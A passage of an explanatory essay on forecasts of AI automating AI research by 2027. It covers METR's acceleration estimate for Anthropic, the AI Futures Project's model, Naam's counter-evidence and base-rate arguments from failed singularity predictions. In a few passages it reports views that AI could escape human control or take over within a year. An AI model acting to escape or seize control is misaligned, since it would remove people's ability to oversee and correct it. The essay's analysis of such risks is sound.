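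METR named three reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes of Anthropic's research progress other than AI, according to the German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. AECI also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports. If a normal rate would have been 25 per cent higher than METR's baseline, the 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.5-fold. Naam makes the related point that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its rivals. But METR might have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

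### How far can outsiders check it?

Outsiders can check very little of it, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR could state its overall conclusions and say that it had relied on evidence it was not allowed to publish.

The missing evidence matters most for predictions about 2027. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and said its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times. The parts that Anthropic removed include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether METR was too cautious or not cautious enough.

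Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping other developers. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

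There is some reason to trust METR's judgement. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In May, it also publicly criticised an Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. But METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about the new evidence, so trusting METR doesn't settle how fast Anthropic is progressing.

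Later claims may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the METR employees can publish assessments without the company's approval. Anthropic can still remove some details, including certain facts about how its models are built. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

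### From a doubled pace to a date

The November forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's two estimates. If Anthropic is going twice as fast and AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). With the same 80 per cent share, the ends of METR's range would give factors of about 1.2 and 2.4.

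Lifland and colleagues stress that raising the pace of progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which does not increase just because researchers work faster. If, for example, the pace rose with the square root of research labour, a 1.7-fold acceleration would require labour to become almost three times as productive.

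The forecasters predict the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028.

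They tried several methods to get a date.

| Method | What it assumes | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research directions keeps improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic keeps handing over its research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
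| Uplift per point | Each further point on the capability index speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The project's own model is right once it matches METR's figure | February 2027 (median) |

The date for research taste depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. The date for uplift per point depends on how much AI was already helping a year earlier. If AI was hardly helping then, its contribution must have grown very quickly since, which gives July. If the staff surveys were accurate, the growth was slower, which gives December. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, so the forecasters infer that an SAR would arrive sooner than that.

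Extending the trend in research taste, labour uplift or automation level leaves out the feedback loop, so the dates from these methods could be too late. But the staff reports may be inflated, which would make the labour-uplift date too early.

Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods didn't share much of their data. Staff reports, automation levels and AECI all come from Anthropic, and METR's estimate also relies on the company's records. If Anthropic's tests overstate its models' research ability, several of the dates would move later. A trend at one company also might not continue after the company has automated its easiest tasks.

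### The model that did not expect this

The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions about how AI progress works. To update it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026. In half of those, an SAR arrives by February 2027. This is earlier than the date from the research-taste extrapolation, partly because the model includes the feedback loop and usually assumes that AI already had better research taste in September, about as good as a typical human researcher's.

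They then also required AI's contribution in May to have been a factor of only 1.2. This made the predicted dates later, because in the futures that matched only the November figure, the contribution typically grew faster than a rise from 1.2 in May to that figure.

This filtering uses a model that had just made a poor prediction. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November at less than 4 per cent. The futures that survive the filter are therefore ones the model had rated unlikely. They show what the model implies if METR's figure is right, but they are not good evidence that the model works well under such conditions.

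The forecasters admit that the miss was serious and consider two kinds of explanation. They may have chosen the wrong values for the model's parameters, or the model may leave out something important. One of their leading explanations is that the model may mishandle AI that can almost automate coding. They call this analysis highly preliminary and did not reach a strong conclusion. The forecast therefore has no agreed explanation for why AI's contribution rose so fast, which also leaves it unclear how long the rise will continue.

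Alternatively, the estimate of 1.7 may be too high. To reach even odds, someone who first gave that figure a 4 per cent chance of being true would need evidence 24 times more likely if it were true than if it were false. METR's report may not be that strong on its own, because its range is wide and some data are missing. If the true figure were 1.2, near the bottom of the range, the model would not need fixing.

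Anthropic's technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's estimate, and the report for its Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that people who were astonished by METR's report should have changed their minds months before. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Anthropic also supplied the data for METR's estimate, so its own estimates aren't independent confirmation, but they do make a simple mistake by METR less likely.

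### Others who changed their forecasts

Christiano, who expects a continuous takeoff, also became much more alarmed. He discussed how soon AI might escape human control in the Hinton Lectures, held over three days in November, and in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz summarises his view as very rapid progress very soon, and that AI could take over in six to twelve months, or between about May and November 2027. Christiano thinks companies should pause until they are much better at aligning and securing their systems.

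His forecast is hard to compare with an SAR in 2027 because it concerns a different event and, in that summary, has no probability attached. Patel also changed his view and now expects superintelligence by 2030, which leaves more than three years for the same trends to slow down.

Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect AI to arrive sooner than they used to think, but he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He is cautious mainly because the past measurements are noisy, and a small error in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default expectation instead of one possibility. He considers it a realistic but unlikely possibility that humanity will lose control of its future that year. He thinks a good plan must work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027.

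### What AI does in real research

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the tasks that AI companies give their systems. Naam found that test results overstate the length of real tasks 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google, and the same comparison covers the AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, AI in late 2026 completes software tasks that would take people months. According to Naam, such tasks are more than a hundred times as long as those the companies report AI completing 80 per cent of the time.

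Exponential growth would close the hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. If real task lengths doubled every four months, as many forecasters assume for tests, that would take a little over two years. Naam therefore puts more weight on the growth rate than on the size of the gap. He reports that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted. If he is right, the gap will widen, and dates extrapolated from test results will become less and less realistic.

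OpenAI's figures support his claim about the level of ability better than his claim about growth. In October its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours and 35 per cent of those of four to eight hours, so doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. On that scale, the gains of 22 or 23 points since March correspond to about two doublings in task length in seven months, which is close to the pace that METR measures on tests.

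This calculation is rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. It could still be consistent with Naam's finding if most of the improvement came before June, or if the length of the tasks agents can attempt is growing faster than their reliability. The second possibility matters for an SAR, because unreliable agents need someone to check their work. An agent that succeeds at a third of day-long tasks can save a researcher a lot of time, but the researcher has to find out which third, and a company that fired all its researchers would have nobody to do this.

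The agents were good at monitoring training runs but succeeded at only 35 per cent of tasks that involved launching them. OpenAI concludes that people remain a core part of its research. It aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's date for a system that may be more capable.

OpenAI's staff nevertheless find the agents very valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. These answers suggest a large benefit, though people may be more willing to give up colleagues in a survey than in practice. Heavy use is also weaker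 evidence than completed research, because running more agents increases it even if they fail.

Anthropic's evidence measures how fast the company as a whole improves its models' test results, while OpenAI's measures how often agents complete particular tasks alone, so neither refutes the other. AI can double the pace of research while people still supervise every important step. The dispute is about whether that supervision will soon become unnecessary, and OpenAI has published more of the relevant data. Naam calls Anthropic irresponsible for claiming that its progress is about to double while holding back its evidence.

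### Tests that no longer measure the best models

It is also getting harder to tell how capable the newest models are. To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, but the best models now complete many of the hardest ones. METR (2026) explained in March that this makes the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but affected older models less.

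Time-horizon estimates can be very uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Those limits are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The evidence from Anthropic has since strengthened the case that it was, but that evidence relies on AECI, another index built from test scores.

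METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and that even a reliable eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could replace someone for a working day. The tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, and the people who set the human times, like new employees, know little about the project beforehand. AI does worse when the work is messier or when people judge the whole result.

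These limits could make AI look weaker than it is, if the tests are too easy for the best models, or closer to replacing researchers than it is, if the tests leave out the hardest parts of research. In Kinniment and colleagues' update for METR, AI systems designed evaluations that none of METR's researchers found useful, which suggests that the tests do leave out hard parts of research.

### What should happen in 2027

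The two sides make different predictions, some of which should be checkable by mid-2027. If AI raised Anthropic's pace by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, adding another 0.5 would bring the factor to 2.2 by May 2027. If the gain above 1 instead grew in the same proportion as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the factor would be about 3.5. The AI Futures Project should expect a marked increase, since its methods put the arrival of an SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028. Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on automation, expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, according to Mowshowitz.

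Naam's argument implies that people will still direct the research in 2027 and that the gap between tests and real work will have grown. He puts the length of task that OpenAI's agents can complete at 16 minutes, with an 80 per cent success rate. If that length doubled every four months from October 2026, it would reach about an hour by the end of June 2027 and three hours by the end of December. If growth is as slow as he argues, the tasks will be shorter than that.

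| What to look for | If an SAR is coming in 2027 | If Naam is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the pace of research by mid-2027 | Well above 1.7 | Near 1.7 or lower, or visible mainly on tests |
| Success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by mid-2027 | Above 60 per cent and rising faster | Below 60 per cent |
| Gap between tests and real tasks by mid-2027 | Shrinking | Wider than 33-fold |
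| Human researchers at the end of 2027 | A leading company could do without them | Still needed to choose, check and correct the work |
| White-collar work at the end of 2027 | A 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI can do all of it | AI still fails many ordinary tasks |

The 60 per cent in the table assumes that OpenAI's figure keeps rising by about three points a month. At that rate it would reach 79 per cent in December 2027, which would not be enough to replace every researcher, especially since much research takes longer than eight hours. By this measure, the forecast of an SAR in 2027 holds only if improvement speeds up from its 2026 rate.

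Mowshowitz's view fits a result between the two columns. He expects AI to advance much faster in 2027 than in earlier years, but he would not be surprised if no SAR had arrived by December. If AI's contribution doubled again that year but companies still needed their researchers, the result would count against Naam's pessimism about growth, but it would not make the AI Futures Project's date correct.

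The forecast would no longer apply if companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, while President Trump and the head of the chip-maker Nvidia disagreed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align an SAR.

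## How much should past failures count against the next date?

Someone who has studied none of the evidence for a singularity in 2027 can still argue against that date from the record of past predictions. No singularity has occurred in any of the predicted windows that have closed so far. The people who chose those windows included some of the most able researchers in the field, and they did not all make the same mistake, since Good reasoned from evolution and Moravec from computing power. When the next forecaster says that the new evidence is strong, a sceptic can reply that the earlier evidence looked good at the time too, and can expect the new date to fail without finding the flaw in the argument for it. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years*, calls today's predictions about AI "very unlikely to come true" and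 compares them with the wild ones that scientists made about the Human Genome Project.

deBoer adds a rule of his own, which is to take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him the thing happening now. That rule would exclude every warning, good or bad. The argument from the record doesn't need it.

### What twenty misses are worth

Laplace's rule of succession quantifies the argument. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If 20 dated forecasts have all missed, the rule gives the next one a 1/22 chance of being right, or about 4.5 per cent.

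This assumes that the forecasts are independent trials with the same unknown chance of success. But several forecasters relied on the same hardware trend, and some chose a single year while Vinge gave a range of twenty-five. The rule also assumes that, before the first forecast, every chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely. That is generous to the forecasters, because it implies a 95 per cent probability that at least one of the twenty forecasts would come true. A version of the rule that gives the first forecast a 1 in 20 chance gives the next one, after twenty failures, a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5 per cent.

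A more basic difficulty is that a singularity can happen only once, so any list of past predictions compiled before it happens will contain only misses, however good the best forecaster on the list is.

### The forecaster and the event

The misses can still show that a particular forecaster or method is unreliable. Suppose a man has named five years in turn and been wrong each time, and an observer initially gave his method a 50 per cent chance of working. Each date has a 50 per cent chance of being right if the method works, and a 5 per cent chance, by luck, if it is worthless. The probability of five misses is then 0.5⁵, or 3 per cent, if the method works, and 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the method works falls from 50 per cent to about 4 per cent.

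The observer also believes, for reasons that have nothing to do with this man, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a singularity in the next ten years. To update that figure, she has to ask whether his five false alarms would have been less likely if one were coming. Excitable people name dates in any case, so suppose that the probability of the alarms was 90 per cent either way. The new figure is

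(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.2

and nothing has changed. If she had trusted the man's sixth date and raised her estimate to 40 per cent because of it, she should now go most of the way back to 20. But his failures give her no reason to go below 20, because they only cancel what his word had added.

Some failures do count against a singularity, because they show that it is harder to bring about than people thought. Computers became about as powerful as Moravec had predicted, but they did not gain humanlike abilities by 2010. This was evidence against his theory that hardware was the main obstacle, so anyone who shared it had reason to expect a longer wait.

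How much such a failure should count against a theory depends on how likely the theory made the predicted event. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares a theory that each new type of Western weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2 per cent risk of Russia using a tactical nuclear bomb with a theory that there is no risk. If the two start at even odds, three new weapons without a nuclear attack lower the probability of the first theory only to 48.5 per cent. If it had put the risk at 50 per cent each time, its probability would have fallen to 11 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a few quiet years should badly damage the credibility of someone who keeps announcing that a singularity will probably come this year, but should hardly affect that of someone who gives each year a few per cent chance.

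Alexander's other example is a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it, feels fine, and hears the same warning about a higher dose. The doctor will be wrong every time until a dose does harm, and by then the patient may have stopped listening. This is a good reply to people who mock repeated warnings, if something like the dose is rising. AI has become more capable between warnings, so the comparison is fair for warnings that refer to what AI can do. It doesn't help a forecaster whose only reason for choosing a later date is that the earlier one has passed.

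### The view from the day before

A list of failed dates would look the same on the day before a singularity as it would if none were ever coming. On 16 December 1903, the day before the Wright brothers flew, a historian could have compiled a long and accurate list of people who had wrongly promised flying machines. Yudkowsky points out in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that people foresaw both powered flight and nuclear weapons but got the dates wrong in both directions.

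In these cases the event did come, but the end of the world has an equally long list of failed dates. The selection effect therefore doesn't make a singularity more likely, but it does mean that we can't tell from an unbroken run of failures alone whether an event is close or will never happen.

The length of the wait is some evidence, though. Someone who thought in 1960 that a singularity had a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year should have given odds of about 1,000 to 1 against still waiting at the end of 2026, and now has very good reason to lower the 10 per cent estimate. If they had instead put the yearly chance at 1 in 300, they would have given themselves an 80 per cent chance of still waiting, and would have learned little from the wait.

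Even a long run of failed predictions can understate the risk of an event if that risk is rising. Suppose a man has predicted his aunt's death every year since she turned 80. By her ninetieth birthday, all ten predictions have failed, and Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The real risk of dying at 90 is roughly 1 in 7, about three times what it was at 80. Mortality tables give a much better estimate than his record does. No such tables exist for a singularity, because nobody has ever seen one happen, so people fall back on the record of past predictions.

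### Counting years of effort

Years make better trials than forecasts do, because the number of years doesn't depend on how many people chose to make predictions. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference. Since then, this person has learned only how many researchers and how much computing power go into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the coming years. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. If a singularity requires AGI first, it is less likely than AGI in the same period.

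The record to the end of 2026 contains 71 years of failure. Laplace's rule gives a 1/73 chance of success in 2027 and a 4 per cent chance from 2027 to 2029.

Davidson considers the plain rule too optimistic, because it implies that in 1956 there was a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. He replaces the rule's initial 50 per cent with a lower "first-trial probability", based on how hard AGI would have seemed before anyone tried to build it. If this probability is 1/N, his preferred version gives a chance of 1/(N + n) for the next year after n failures. He chooses N by looking at classes of achievement that AGI might resemble, though he thinks the arguments from these comparisons are all fairly weak. The table uses his formula to give the chance of AGI after 71 failures.

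| What AGI might resemble | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 4.0 per cent |
| The ambitious goals of serious sciences, read optimistically | 1/50 | 2.4 per cent |
| Technologies that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 1.5 per cent |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 1.2 per cent |
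| The ambitious goals of serious sciences, read conservatively | 1/300 | 0.8 per cent |
| The same goals, at his lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.1 per cent |

Davidson's central figure is 1/300. He considers the sciences the most relevant comparison and lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, though he warns that the list leaves out fields that failed. The estimate based on mathematical conjectures has the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

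With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 71 failed years lower the yearly chance only from 0.33 to 0.27 per cent, so nearly all of the scepticism comes from the starting assumption. Davidson therefore concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. In 2021 he found that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5 per cent must in effect have believed, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

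Counting calendar years also gives 1975 and 2025 equal weight, although far more people and machines worked on AI in 2025. As an alternative, Davidson counts each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. He assumes this total grows by 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research in general, so a year of AI research contains more trials than a year of typical research. This raises his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 per cent. The same inputs give about 1.5 per cent for 2027 to 2029, nearly double the 0.8 per cent from counting years.

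The estimate for 2036 rises to 15 per cent if each 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system counts as a trial. A year in which that computing power quadruples contains 139 trials, compared with 34 in a year when it grows by 40 per cent. This method makes sense only if computing power drives progress, and Davidson gives that idea less than a third of the weight in his overall estimate of 8 per cent.

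A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide by the research group Epoch AI, called the framework useless, arguing that there was never a clear-cut first trial with a sensible probability. That probability does come from judgement, but a sceptic who says that AGI is unlikely in the next three years relies on a similar number without writing it down.

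A more serious limit, which Davidson acknowledges, is that the framework ignores all evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. The systems of November 2026 are much closer, so the figures should now be lowered by less, and they may even need to be raised.

### Choosing the class

The answer differs by a factor of forty between the top and bottom rows of the table, although every row uses the same 71 years of failure. The starting year matters too. Laplace's rule gives 10 per cent for 2027 to 2029 if the count begins in 2000, about when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, and 1.3 per cent if it begins with the industrial revolution in 1800. Davidson argues that if the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, ancient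 years should count for much less because technology changed so slowly then.

The same disagreement appears in less formal arguments. *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years. A commenter answered that superintelligence has only a very small chance of arriving in any particular decade out of all possible decades. That is correct if the reference class is all possible decades, but most of those had no computers. For AGI, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence, Davidson's central figure is 1.3 per cent over five years.

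Some reference classes favour early dates. A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* argues that the number of people interested in AI's arrival grows exponentially, so most of them live shortly before it happens, and a typical one should expect it after about one more doubling. However, someone interested in AI during the 1980s boom could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong. The argument also depends on interest growing until AI arrives, but people could get bored first.

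Gwern (2025), in *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, makes fun of this procedure. The doomsday argument infers how long something will last from how long it has already lasted, assuming that the observer is not at a special point in its history. Gwern applied it to mentions of the doomsday argument itself on LessWrong, a web forum founded in 2009. After 16 years of mentions, the median forecast was 16 more, to 2041. Alexey Turchin had earlier arrived at 2043 by counting from 1993 and using believers in the argument as the reference class. Gwern jokingly credits the agreement to "divine benevolence". Laplace's rule extrapolates in the same way, and after 71 years without AGI it gives even odds of another 72 without it.

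### Williams and Mowshowitz

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams defended what he calls responsible scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people do. He doubts that AI will automate its own development within a few years, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically very soon afterwards. One of his general reasons is default scepticism. He writes that "crazy things rarely happen" and that these claims together predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history.

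This is a better argument than the list of failed dates, because it is about the event itself rather than predictions of it. It would have applied equally to the first person who predicted a singularity. The selection effect doesn't weaken it much, since people lived through the industrial revolution and could count it afterwards. Davidson's row for technologies that transform society gives a number for the same argument, but the number is based on only two past cases.

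Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument against the people he affectionately calls crazy. Sceptics must therefore allow that they may be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. At most, the sceptical arguments show that change will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than the enthusiasts expect, not that it will go in a different direction. If Williams is right, the 2027 forecasts are probably too early, which is a less serious error than predicting something that will never happen.

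He also observes that the recent record on AI's capabilities seems to favour the enthusiasts over many of their critics, and cites the superforecasters' miss on the Olympiad gold medal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says that at each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019, Pinker, a psychologist, seems to have thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent. This is an opponent's summary of Pinker's views. But predictions that AI won't get much better have had a poor record lately, as have predictions that it will soon do everything, so anyone who argues from past failures has to decide whose failures to count.

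A forecaster's past errors matter to a reader who can't check the evidence and must decide how far to trust the forecaster's judgement. Mowshowitz dismisses this kind of scorekeeping: "Past predictive failures are not what is important." He was writing mainly about people who had been too slow to notice how fast AI was advancing, and he wanted them to think about what happens next, which is sound advice for planning. He thinks anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 no significant chance is making a clear mistake. Because Williams puts limits on scepticism, the two men are fairly close on this point.

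The remaining disagreement is about the strength of the new evidence. To reach 45 per cent for 2027, roughly Mowshowitz's figure for a Superhuman AI Researcher, someone who starts from Laplace's 1.4 per cent needs evidence about 60 times more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. Starting from Davidson's central figure, the evidence must be about 300 times more likely. (AI that can only do AI research should be somewhat easier to build than AGI, so the real requirements are a little lower.)

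Such strong evidence is possible. If AGI could arrive at any time over several centuries, we should expect only a small share of the years before it to have AI agents that succeed at real research tasks as often as OpenAI's do now. But Simon and Minsky also thought they saw signs that little work remained, and they misread them.

### What would set a forecast apart?

A forecast should start with a better chance than its predecessors if it differs from them in ways that affect accuracy. Extending a measured quantity is not enough on its own, because Moravec did that too. In Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary Moravec defends his date by pointing to how regular his graph of computing power looks. The forecasts for 2027 have an advantage because they use measurements of AI doing research, which is much closer to the predicted event than computing power is, but they still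 depend on the assumption that success on tests will lead to research without human supervision.

Stated probabilities let readers work out in advance how much a miss should lower their trust in a forecaster. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range is a 50 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Suppose a sceptic says 5 per cent, and a reader trusts the two equally. If 2028 begins without such AI, the reader's trust in the project should fall from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent. If the AI does arrive, trust should rise to 91 per cent. One miss should therefore reduce trust in the project without eliminating it, while three in a row at the same odds would reduce it to 13 per cent.

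Some sceptics will want to count more than that. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away, but also reports that the scenario *AI 2027* treated it as the single most likely year and that its authors' medians were later. Listing the scenario as a failed prediction in January 2028 would count a miss against people who had thought the date was probably wrong. Pinker also notes that Alexander puts the probability that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three without naming any dates. An estimate without a date can't be counted as a failed date, but it also can't be checked by waiting for a date to pass.

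Most of the failed predictions also lacked public revision. Luu found that poor predictors had hardly ever examined their past errors seriously, so they had no way to improve. The AI Futures Project examines its errors in public, though it has not yet settled why its model did not predict METR's result. If a forecaster doesn't know why the old date was wrong, a new one may be no better, as happened with Good's revised dates.

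The forecasts for 2027 also have much in common with the ones that failed. They extend a trend beyond anything people have observed, towards an event that will be hard to recognise. Their most impressive evidence comes from people who are building the technology and are excited about it. Luu's poor predictors liked to explain everything with a few big ideas, such as the supreme importance of Moore's law, and these forecasts rely similarly on the idea that AI will speed up AI research. Lifland was right to say openly that he had changed his mind between August and November, but because his date could move by years in three months, the evidence can't have constrained it very tightly.
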